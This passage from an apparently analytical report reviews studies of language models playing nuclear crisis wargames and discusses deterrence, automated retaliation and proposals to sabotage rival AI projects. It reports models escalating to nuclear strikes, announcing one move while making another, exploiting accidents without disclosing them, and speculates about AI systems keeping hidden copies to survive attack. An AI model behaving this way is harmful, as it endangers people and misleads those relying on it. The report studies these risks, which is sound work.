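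Rivera and colleagues tested five models, all now old, in three scenarios, with ten games for each pairing of model and scenario. They scored a conciliatory step at −2, posturing at 4, non-violent escalation at 12, violence at 28 and a nuclear attack at 60. Every model escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly afterwards, even when no nation had attacked another before the game. The nations also built up their armed forces, although they could have disarmed.

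In games played by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the average escalation score per nation sometimes rose by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no pattern that would have predicted when. Many nations could have turned aggressive together, or one nation could have escalated sharply, and the average alone doesn't show which happened. For example, one nuclear attack adds 60 points to one nation's score, which raises the average of the eight nations by 7.5. The average rises by the same amount if five nations each take one hostile but non-violent step.

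GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 used them about once per game in the scenario that began peacefully, and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training, used them about 20 times per game. GPT-4-Base once wrote, "We have it! Let's use it." In another game, GPT-3.5 planned a full nuclear attack on a rival, which was another copy of GPT-3.5, because the rival had acquired nuclear weapons.

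People who play similar games tend to be more cautious than language models, according to Rivera and colleagues. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the models in that study were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were very sensitive to how researchers described the scenario, and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. If models still had that last weakness, their behavior would hardly depend on whether an opponent was a copy of themselves or a different system. But when Payne set three newer models against one another, they produced detailed assessments of their opponents.

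### A nuclear tournament between three models

Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all. One state had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a far larger army, roughly like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

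Each turn, both players assessed the situation and forecast the other's next move. They then announced the move they intended to make and chose their actual move, which could be different. Neither saw the other's choice until both had committed. The 30 possible moves ranged from complete surrender, through protests, sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

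The table separates nuclear signalling, such as announcing that nuclear weapons are "under consideration", from more serious acts. Each model appeared 14 times, counting a game between two copies of the same model as two appearances.

| Model | Nuclear signalling or beyond | Tactical nuclear use or beyond | Threat against cities or beyond | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
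| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The second column of percentages may slightly overstate actual nuclear use, because a threat to destroy cities is higher on Payne's ladder than a limited strike. Three times, a state made such a threat when nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon.

Threats and strikes rarely worked as deterrents. After any nuclear act, including a signal, the opponent de-escalated 25% of the time. After tactical nuclear use or anything more severe, the opponent de-escalated 18% of the time by one of Payne's counts and 14% by another.

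Eight of the 30 available moves involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly. The mildest move any model made was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which accounted for about 7% of choices.

Payne finds this alarming and suggests that models may learn in training how to escalate but not how to give in. A simpler explanation is that the game gave a player trying to win little reason to concede anything. Whichever player made the more aggressive move gained territory, generally in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and a player who gained enough won outright. Several prompts also included warnings that leaders who backed down would lose their allies or invite new challenges.

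### Deadlines and accidents

GPT-5.2 escalated more and won more often when games had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four of its matches against other models and reached the level of tactical nuclear use in only one of six appearances. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it won six of eight matches and reached that level in all of them. One of these games was a contest for mining rights in which whoever held more territory after turn 15 would take everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", launched a limited strike and won.

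Payne suspects that OpenAI's safety training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, not a ban on it, and that a deadline could push the model over that threshold. Nobody outside the company can check this. Whatever the cause, a developer that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have thought it was a very restrained adviser. Claude changed in the opposite direction, from six wins out of six without a deadline to two out of six with one.

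But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios from the games without them. In one, the enemy was about to launch a surprise attack, and in another, it planned to overthrow the government. GPT-5.2 may therefore have behaved differently partly because the stakes were higher.

Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a player chose a move at or above nuclear signalling, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a move one to three steps higher. Only that player knew the result was unintended. At 10% per move, a player that makes ten such moves has a 65% chance of at least one accident. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games.

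Two of the three full nuclear wars began this way. In one game GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, and in another it chose several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The simulation turned both moves into attacks on the enemy's capital and population. GPT-5.2 never chose that step itself, but it had already escalated so far that a single accident was enough to cause a full nuclear war.

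In a game whose prompt stated that whichever side struck first would probably survive and dominate, Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war on turn 4. It reasoned that its chance to pre-empt the enemy was disappearing. This is Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, though here the prompt supplied the fear. Claude was more sceptical in the same scenario, noting that the intelligence it had been given was only moderately reliable, and it opened by pulling its forces back.

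No model told its opponent that an accident had been unintended, even though the prompts invited them to consider doing so. Several planned to exploit their own accidents, because an opponent that thought them reckless might give way. Their opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent showed a "consistent escalation bias". A real government might try to explain an accident, for example over a hotline, but it would still have trouble being believed.

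### Like and unlike opponents

Payne's tournament is one of the few experiments that match models against both other models and copies of themselves. In the games between copies, the first nuclear step came on turn 4 for Claude, turn 6 for GPT-5.2 and turn 1 for Gemini. GPT-5.2's step can only have been a signal, because neither copy went any further in 40 turns. The Claude game ended by turn 7 and the Gemini game by turn 9.

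Twenty of the 21 games reached at least the level of tactical nuclear use, including all 18 between different models and two of the three between copies of the same model. The exception was the game between two copies of GPT-5.2.

This single exception is very little evidence in favour of similarity. If it had fallen on a game at random, there was a one-in-seven chance that the game would be between copies. GPT-5.2 also played its copy without a deadline, and without one it was restrained against every opponent. With a deadline, two copies might have treated each other as GPT-5.2 treated Claude and Gemini.

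In one scenario, both leaders were defending their reputation in front of wavering allies. The match between Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities within 16 turns, and the one between GPT-5.2 and Claude reached a nuclear attack on a homeland military base within 19. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they stayed at signalling for all 40 turns, although one was slowly losing territory throughout. Peace seems to have depended more on both players being restrained than on their being alike. When only one was restrained, the other took advantage of it.

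Models lost several games partly because they misread opponents unlike themselves. At low stakes, Claude's moves matched its announcements 84% of the time. In the middle of the escalation ladder, where nuclear moves began, its moves went further than it had announced 70% of the time. GPT-5.2, whose own moves mostly matched its announcements, interpreted this as a sign that Claude could not control its escalation, and it lost the game decisively. Payne interprets Claude's behavior as a deliberate tactic.

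Claude made the reverse mistake on turn 11 of a 12-turn game. It was close to total victory and wrote that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening because an earlier nuclear threat had come to nothing. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. Gemini twice pointed to GPT-5.2's record of empty threats shortly before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. On one of these occasions, Gemini wrote that the threats might hide preparations for a real strike but still forecast only another threat.

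A copy of GPT-5.2 might not have done better. Players saw what their opponent had announced and done over the last five turns, so a copy would have seen the same record of restraint. When Claude played its own copy, one of the two was near defeat on turn 5. On turn 7 it surprised the other by threatening to destroy its cities, while the other made a much milder threat, and it went on to win the game. Payne's explanation is that each copy found the other's threats believable, and that this made both more aggressive because both were committed to pressing ahead rather than holding back.

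### What a third player changes

All of Payne's games had two players, so they provide little evidence about larger groups. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, compared two players with three in a much simpler game. Each round, every player either attacks or does nothing, and any attack ends the game. From best to worst, a player's possible outcomes are attacking alone, peace, a mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games of every version, apparently always against copies of themselves.

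| Version of the game | Games that ended in war | Games in which two or more attacked at once |
|---|---|---|
| Two players who don't know how long the game will last | 65% | 34% |
| The same with three players | 81% | 64% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% | 65% |
| Two players who can send public messages | 43% | 9% |

Three-player games ended in war more often than two-player games partly because there was one more player who might attack. GPT-5 Mini went to war in 75% of its two-player games, which is what we would expect if each copy independently attacked half the time. At that rate, three copies would go to war in 87.5% of games, but they did so in 95%. The additional player alone can't explain any of Sonnet's increase. Sonnet never attacked in the basic two-player game, but 30% of its three-player games ended in war.

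Adding a third player had a larger effect on joint attacks. All three copies attacked at once in 33 of the 80 games, whereas about 18 would be expected if each copy had decided independently and been as likely to attack as it was in a pair. In one of these games, GPT-5 reasoned that "if any would attack, attacking avoids my worst". This is pre-emption, and it appeared among players with the same goals and design because each now faced two others that might attack.

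Being copies of each other doesn't seem to have synchronised the players by itself. In the basic two-player version, both attacked at once in 27 of the 80 games. Independent players with the same tendencies would have done so in about 26.

When Chupilkin told the players that the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war, including all of Sonnet's. Every version had a ten-round limit, so only the players' knowledge of it had changed. Many players reasoned that the other player would attack in the tenth round, because nobody could retaliate afterwards. It was therefore better to attack in the ninth, and by the same logic in the eighth, and so on back to the first. Most of the attacks came in the first round. This comparison isolates the effect of a deadline better than Payne's does, because the story and the stakes stayed the same.

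Public messages nearly eliminated joint attacks, even though players could break their promises. In one game, GPT-5 proposed that each side announce any attack one round in advance, which would have removed the fear of surprise. In another, it responded to a peace offer by announcing an immediate attack. Of the 34 wars that still occurred, 27 had only one attacker.

The four models differed widely in how often they fought, from 33% of games for Sonnet to 96% for GPT-5. Yet adding a third player or revealing the length of the game made all four more warlike. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found a similar pattern among eight newer models from American, European and Chinese developers in a simulated dispute over the sovereignty of Greenland. Text that primed the models to think in terms of coercion made all eight escalate more, though by different amounts. Differing systems may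 therefore turn aggressive at the same time if they all face the same pressure. One example would be a deadline that applies to every party in a crisis, such as an ultimatum.

### What made the players calmer

Some of this behaviour is easy to change. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the neutral version of Rivera's eight-nation game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly zero, which makes the model's answers less random, reduced the average escalation score by 48%. Extreme actions were rare but scored very high, so the average may have fallen mainly because a model that sticks to its most probable choices takes fewer extreme actions.

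Instructions also reduced escalation. When the prompt told each nation to think privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted, the average score fell by 57%. Nuclear attacks, which otherwise happened about six times in ten games, disappeared. A more neutral request to balance the nation's aims against unwanted reactions reduced the score by 28%, and a short summary of research on escalation reduced it by only 8%. Even with the most effective instruction, scores rose during the game, but on the last day they were about 40% lower than without it.

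Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. One small model and ten games per setting are limited evidence for that conclusion. Running more games also wouldn't address the fact that all eight nations received the calming instruction, whereas rival governments would each write their own. Payne's games suggest that a state may be exploited if its system is the only restrained one, and a government that expected this would have a reason to remove the instruction.

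The goals people assign may matter even more than such instructions. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players act for two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a border crisis. The players could propose any move and set their own aims. They avoided war, although they staged some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear strikes.

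League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also note that their game, unlike Payne's, left goals open and let players choose their moves freely, so they can't tell which difference prevented war. Still, a single instruction to one side was enough to cause a nuclear war in a crisis that the players had twice resolved. Two governments that bought the same cautious system could each override its caution with such an instruction, without changing the model.

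An older explanation is that models learn to escalate from their training data. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to end a war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires enemies to believe them. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts don't enter the training data. If Panda and Reddie are right, this bias would be a shared cause of escalation in models from every developer. The two explanations are compatible, because a model could have learned aggressive habits that appear only when it has something to win.

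### How far the games can be trusted

Panda and Reddie mainly object that people draw the wrong lesson from such games. Wargames exist to study human judgement, they argue, so a game without human players provides evidence only about language models. That objection has less force here, because this report is about how AI systems behave. But the models in these experiments play heads of state, a role that nobody proposes to give them. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of nuclear use, according to the announcement of Scale AI's *Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). An AI adviser whose recommendation passes through a general and a president has far less opportunity to start a war than the models in these games did.

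Payne also gave the models roles to play. The instructions described one leader as cautious and concerned about his image, and the other as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk. When Gemini wrote that its unpredictability was a tool, it was partly following its script. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own habits in either role. This is a reasonable argument that the models differ from one another, but it doesn't show how aggressive any of them would be without a script.

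In some games, a language model also acts as referee. GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries in Rivera's game, whichever model was playing, and the nations based their next moves on those summaries. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that when models write both the moves and the results, the refereeing can escalate a conflict. A referee that describes a border patrol as an incursion may provoke a response that the patrol alone would not have. Matlin accepts open-ended wargames as a way to expose failures in AI systems, but not as proof that a system is safe.

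The samples are also small, since each model in Payne's tournament played its own copy only once. The models are older than the best ones available at the end of 2026, and there is some reason to think newer ones might do better. In Anthropic's test with three agents rewriting the same program, described earlier, the most capable model nearly always reached a truce, while older ones kept fighting. However, no agent in that test was about to lose a war, and GPT-5.2 was also peaceful when it had plenty of time.

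None of these experiments independently varied both the number of players and the diversity of their models. Rivera always used eight copies of the same model. Payne mixed models but had only two players, and Chupilkin changed the number of players without mixing models. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes work on more realistic scenarios, including a 2035 war between the United States, China and Russia, but simulating such a war would not separate the effects of number and diversity either.

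A direct test would need four versions of the same game: two copies of one model, two different models, eight copies of one model, and eight different models. Players would need the same goals and rules in every version, and researchers would need to record how many players escalated on the same turn, which Rivera's average score doesn't show. They would also need far more games than Payne played. In Chupilkin's study, with 80 games of each type, three-player games ended in war 16 percentage points more often than two-player games. With only 20 of each, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four.

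## How far the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds

In Payne's tournament, the opponent backed down after only a quarter of nuclear acts. Deterrence has worked much better among real governments. Nine states have nuclear weapons and several of them are enemies, yet nobody has used one in war since 1945. If deterrence can restrain nine governments with differing values, it might also restrain ten AI systems, or ten states that rely on them.

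Deterrence works when each side expects to lose more than it could gain by attacking. Four conditions made this expectation reasonable for the United States and the Soviet Union. Each country could retaliate after being attacked, knew who its main enemy was, and could probably tell where an attack had come from. Their leaders also usually had at least a few minutes to think.

### Whether the victim can strike back

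Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, removes much of the attacker's gain. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) note in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that the threat of mutual destruction eventually led both superpowers to reduce the role of pre-emption in their war plans.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for this effect. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's whole arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of mounting the strike. If a side that waits loses nothing, striking first makes sense only when victory is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With D at 1,000 and I at 10, victory must be worth more than about 122 if the strike has a 90% chance of success, and more than 9,100 if the chance is 10%.

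The same paper assumes that the loser of a race to build an AI system that surpasses people at everything has no second strike. If the leader controls its system, it dominates everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone suffers, so waiting is no longer safe for the side that is behind. This conclusion depends on the winner's lead being total, which is much less certain than the destruction a surviving missile submarine can cause.

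AI could also weaken states' existing second-strike capabilities by helping an attacker find submarines and mobile missile launchers. Horowitz (2026) doubts that this will be easy in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. The launchers move while the attacker's weapons are on their way, and tracking submarines would take a huge number of sensors. The attacker would also have to find nearly all of them at once. If it had an independent 90% chance of locating each of ten submarines, its chance of locating all ten would be only about 35%.

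Horowitz expects states to avoid risky uses of AI in their nuclear forces if they are confident in their second-strike capability, and expects more vulnerable states, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting. AI advice is a particular concern for these two states because the language models in Jensen's benchmark chose nuclear options two to three times as often for them as for the United States.

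Having several enemies makes a second strike harder to secure. Suppose a state has 100 missiles and needs 20 to retaliate effectively, and each enemy's attack would destroy 60% of its remaining missiles. It would have 40 left after an attack by one enemy, which is enough to retaliate, but only 16 after attacks by two, which is too few.

AI systems fighting on their own behalf might survive an attack more easily than a missile force, because they could keep copies in many places. But hidden copies deter an enemy only if it believes they exist, and revealing their location as proof would help the enemy delete them. Retaliation must also destroy something the attacker values. Governments want to keep their cities, but an AI that only wants to make paperclips may not care about being deleted if its successor will make just as many. Differing goals therefore make deterrence harder, since a threat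 that deters one system may not deter another.

### Knowing whom to punish

Radar and satellites can usually trace a missile to the state that launched it. A cyberattack is much harder to trace, and it may be the easiest way for an AI system to attack. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes wargames in which officers, officials and academics could sometimes exploit a weakness in the enemy's nuclear command network, and many did. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups that had this advantage launched a nuclear attack.

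A state with one serious enemy can guess who attacked it. But if a state has nine equally likely suspects and no other evidence, and it retaliates against one of them, the attacker expects only a ninth of the punishment. Eight times out of nine, the retaliation hits an innocent state, which may fight back. An attacker could exploit this to provoke a war between two of its rivals.

Governments would also find it harder to know what AI systems a rival has than what nuclear weapons it has. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, though a treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can establish what an AI system will do in a crisis, and a government could replace the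 system as soon as the inspectors left.

### Whether there is time to decide

A missile launched from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than half that. AI could give governments more time to decide by recognising a launch sooner. But faster conventional fighting could make them fear losing before they can decide anything. Horowitz warns that they might then let local commanders launch without further orders, or plan to retaliate on a warning alone. A flash war would leave still less time, and a more accurate warning would be of little use to a government with only seconds to respond.

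### Whether more powers mean more danger

Political scientists were debating how the number of powers affects the risk of war long before anyone considered AI systems as possible powers. In *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued that a world with several powers should have fewer serious wars than a world with two. One reason they gave was that states with many possible partners have overlapping interests, so two that quarrel over a border may still need each other for trade.

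Another reason was that governments have limited attention. Deutsch and Singer suggested that a quarrel is unlikely to escalate far unless it takes up at least a tenth of a government's attention to foreign affairs. Adding powers creates more pairs that could quarrel, but it also leaves each government with a smaller share of attention for each rival.

| Independent powers | Pairs that could quarrel | Average share of attention for each rival |
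|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 25% |
| 10 | 45 | 11% |

They also expected arms races to slow down. When one of two rivals buys bombers, the other assumes they are all meant for it, but when one of ten does, each of the others can assume that most are meant for somebody else.

Kenneth Waltz argued the opposite in *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, also published in 1964. When there are only two great powers, each watches the other everywhere, so neither can gain much ground unnoticed. Waltz welcomed the frequent crises between the United States and the Soviet Union as a sign that each resisted the other early, while the stakes were small. Both were also so much stronger than their allies that losing an ally hardly mattered, whereas in 1914 Germany had felt unable to let Austria-Hungary fall.

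The attention argument depends almost entirely on human limits. Software can watch nine rivals as closely as one, so all 45 pairs in the bottom row could escalate at the same time. The arms race argument depends on a judgement about whom the bombers threaten. If nine systems each answer a rival's build-up at a tenth of its size, their combined response is 0.9 times the original and the build-up fades, but if they each answer at half its size, the response is 4.5 times the original and the build-up grows.

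Governments can have overlapping interests however fast events move, but they need time to remind each other of them. Similarly, the crises Waltz described were useful because leaders had days or weeks to learn what the other side would tolerate. His point about allies holds up better when decisions are automated. If two AI systems were far more capable than all the others, neither would need to follow a reckless junior partner into a war.

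Waltz initially argued that two powers were safer than five. He later argued that a gradual spread of nuclear weapons might make war less likely, because any government facing nuclear retaliation would become cautious. A secure ability to retaliate after an attack could apparently make up for the danger of having more powers. AI systems would be in the worst position if there were many of them and none could count on surviving an attack.

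### Petrov's night and other false alarms

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in a bunker south of Moscow, monitoring Oko, a new satellite network built to detect the flames of American missiles. Tensions were high. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

A siren went off, and the system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and soon four more. Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. If it was, they would have only minutes to respond.

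Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty, doubted the satellite warning because he expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles rather than five, and he didn't fully trust the new system. Ground radar showed nothing, although it would not have detected missiles so early in their flight. He reported a malfunction, but later said he had thought the odds that the warning was real were about even. No missiles arrived, and investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

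Accounts differ on what Stanislav Petrov told his superiors when Soviet satellites falsely warned of an American missile attack in 1983. Schwartz and Horowitz write that he decided not to pass on the warning, whereas Horowitz writes that he reported a fault. In both versions, he relied on knowledge that the satellites didn't provide. An AI system could use such knowledge too, but its developers would have to train it on simulated attacks, because there are almost no real ones.

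In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it mainly data that supported their fears, so its estimates supported them too. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, this contributed to a scare in November 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of some nuclear forces during a NATO exercise. If several states trained their warning systems on similarly selective data, the shared bias could put them all on alert at the same time.

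The research rocket in the opening example also has a real counterpart. In January 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message hadn't reached the radar crews. Aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the case for authorising a nuclear strike, and he waited until it was clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

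### Luck or restraint

Some people conclude from these cases that the world has been lucky. Petrov said his colleagues, professional soldiers with less technical education, would probably have reported an attack. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, by some accounts, the captain of a Soviet submarine wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at the American ships harassing it. He needed the consent of two other officers, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. Arkhipov was on board because he was chief of staff of the flotilla, and other submarines in the group had no third officer to persuade.

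Others see the same record as evidence of strong restraint. If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors could still have doubted it, with good reason. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green know of no war that began by accident, and note that nuclear states have spent vast sums to prevent one. The political scientist Dan Reiter found only three wars since 1816 that began mainly because one side feared an imminent attack, which is some evidence against the idea that reciprocal fear of surprise attack often leads to war.

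The record of false alarms can't show by itself whether each one carried almost no risk of nuclear war or a high risk. If ten serious false alarms had each carried a 26% chance of nuclear war, there would still have been a 5% chance of getting through all ten without one. The record is also biased towards good news, because a false alarm that ended in a large nuclear war would have left fewer people to study it.

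The case for restraint is convincing, but only for an arrangement in which several people had to agree, could disobey or delay, and expected to die if they were wrong. States that replaced these people with AI systems could not assume that the systems would be as careful.

Better accuracy might not make up for the loss of human checks. Suppose a warning system raises ten false alarms per decade and people catch 95% of them. On average, half a false alarm per decade gets through. If a better system raises only one false alarm per decade but acts on it automatically, the expected number of disasters doubles. The safest arrangement would use the better system and keep the human checks, provided that the system's good record didn't lead people to stop checking.

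### The dead hand

The Soviet Union automated part of its nuclear retaliation with a system called Perimeter, or "dead hand". Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and couldn't reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to officers in a protected bunker, who could send up rockets to broadcast the launch order. Historians disagree about the details and about whether the system was ever fully deployed.

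The Soviet Perimeter system may have reduced the danger of a launch on a false alarm. A leader who feared that a first strike would kill everyone able to order retaliation had a reason to launch on the first warning. With Perimeter switched on, the leader could wait to see whether the missiles were real. But the Soviet Union kept the system secret, and a threat can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about it.

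Schwartz and Horowitz studied a more aggressive use of automation. They start from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins if the other can still swerve. A government might similarly make a nuclear threat more believable by letting a machine decide whether to launch, because fear wouldn't stop a machine from carrying out the threat.

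In a 2023 experiment, 800 British adults were asked to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Everyone first read a vague Russian warning to NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. Half then read that Vladimir Putin had explicitly threatened a nuclear strike and would make the final decision himself. The other half read that a computer would launch automatically. The automated threat raised people's estimate of the chance of nuclear use by 12 percentage points more than the other threat. Among those who read the automated threat, 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 11% of the other group.

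In a second survey of about 1,060 people, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the statement that a computer would have the final say. People still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

Schwartz and Horowitz then surveyed 117 Members of Parliament, who put the chance of a nuclear strike at about 39% with or without automation. Even so, the MPs were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the threat when it was automated. The researchers suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have found it easier to justify backing down to voters.

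Automation therefore seems to give a government some advantage, but the effect was modest and inconsistent among the respondents closest to real decisions. Everyone in the surveys also read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order. A real government would struggle to prove that it had switched on such a system and couldn't quietly switch it off.

The experiments also gave only one side an automated system. In a game of chicken, if both drivers throw away their steering wheels, they crash. If ten states each adopted automated retaliation with a 0.5% yearly chance of a false launch, there would be a 63% chance of at least one false launch within twenty years. The state hit by that launch might then retaliate automatically, with its own system working as intended.

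### Deterring a bid for AI dominance

A newer proposal would use deterrence to slow the development of AI itself. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (a co-founder of Scale AI) described mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to gain sole control of a superintelligent AI system, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by secretly corrupting the system's training and end by physically attacking its data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would try.

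MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, but it relies on a different threat. A nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack, while a state relying on MAIM threatens to attack a rival's AI project before it is finished. Mazarr, a RAND researcher, objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The Cold War's two sides avoided direct war because neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would make striking first a policy.

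He expects it to add new routes to war. Each side would study the other's AI projects with growing suspicion and might attack because it had misread them. There is no obvious point at which an attack becomes justified. Neither the United States nor China could destroy the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks, the threat would depend on missiles, which would make it less stable.

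Other critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state ends up without superintelligence whether it gives up its project or its rivals destroy it. If sabotage succeeded nine times out of ten, an ambitious state might prefer a 10% chance of dominance to giving up.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Frightened states would consider sabotage anyway, so they argue that it is better for states to agree in advance on what would provoke it, start with mild steps and let one another inspect their projects. They say that letting a huge fleet of AI systems develop the next generation without human involvement should clearly count as provocation. They expect this process to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals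 time to respond.

They also argue that a deterrent can be somewhat vague. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring nuclear retaliation, and no cyberattack has taken down its power grid. Rivals could still make states that are determined to race spend money on protection that would otherwise go to research.

The reply is persuasive about the incentive to commit sabotage, which Hendrycks and his co-authors didn't invent, but less persuasive about what happens when many states have that incentive. Suppose nine states watch a tenth, and each has an independent 5% chance per year of wrongly concluding that the tenth has crossed the line. The chance that at least one of them makes this mistake in a given year is 37%. Hendrycks and Khoja consider it an advantage that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who committed it, but a state that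 can't identify the saboteur may retaliate against the wrong rival.

The two sides also disagree about whether data centres should be easy to attack. MAIM depends on them staying vulnerable, so its supporters discourage states from fortifying them too heavily. Mazarr would have states promise not to attack one another's AI projects, and disperse and protect their own so that an attack would achieve little. His plan is closer to the logic of a second strike, but it would also make it harder to stop a state that really was seeking dominance. Mazarr thinks a sudden, total lead is unlikely because he expects AI to improve gradually and unevenly. If he is wrong, his plan would leave rivals with few options.

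### Promises to keep people in control

Governments have made more progress on the narrower question of whether a machine may decide to use nuclear weapons. The United States said in 2022 that it would keep a person involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made similar commitments.

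These are political statements rather than treaties with inspectors, and existing nuclear treaties have weakened. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The conference held every five years to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended that year without an agreed text. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes a world of three nuclear "peers", for which the old two-sided treaties are a poor model. It still presents the use of AI in nuclear forces as one of the more promising subjects for a new agreement, partly because China and the United States both lead in AI.

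Most promises of human control concern the final decision, but much of the danger arises earlier. A president who has five minutes to respond to an AI system's high-confidence warning of an attack has only limited control. A state could also keep such a promise and still build a system like the Soviet Perimeter, because officers in a bunker would send the final order.

The American wording goes further than most because it covers the information that reaches the president as well as the order to launch. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that states are already bringing AI into nuclear systems without adequate safeguards, and calls on every nuclear-armed state to review its nuclear systems for ways they could fail. Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents between autonomous military systems, modelled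 on the one the American and Soviet navies used to manage dangerous encounters at sea. States could begin either measure without first agreeing how to inspect one another's software.
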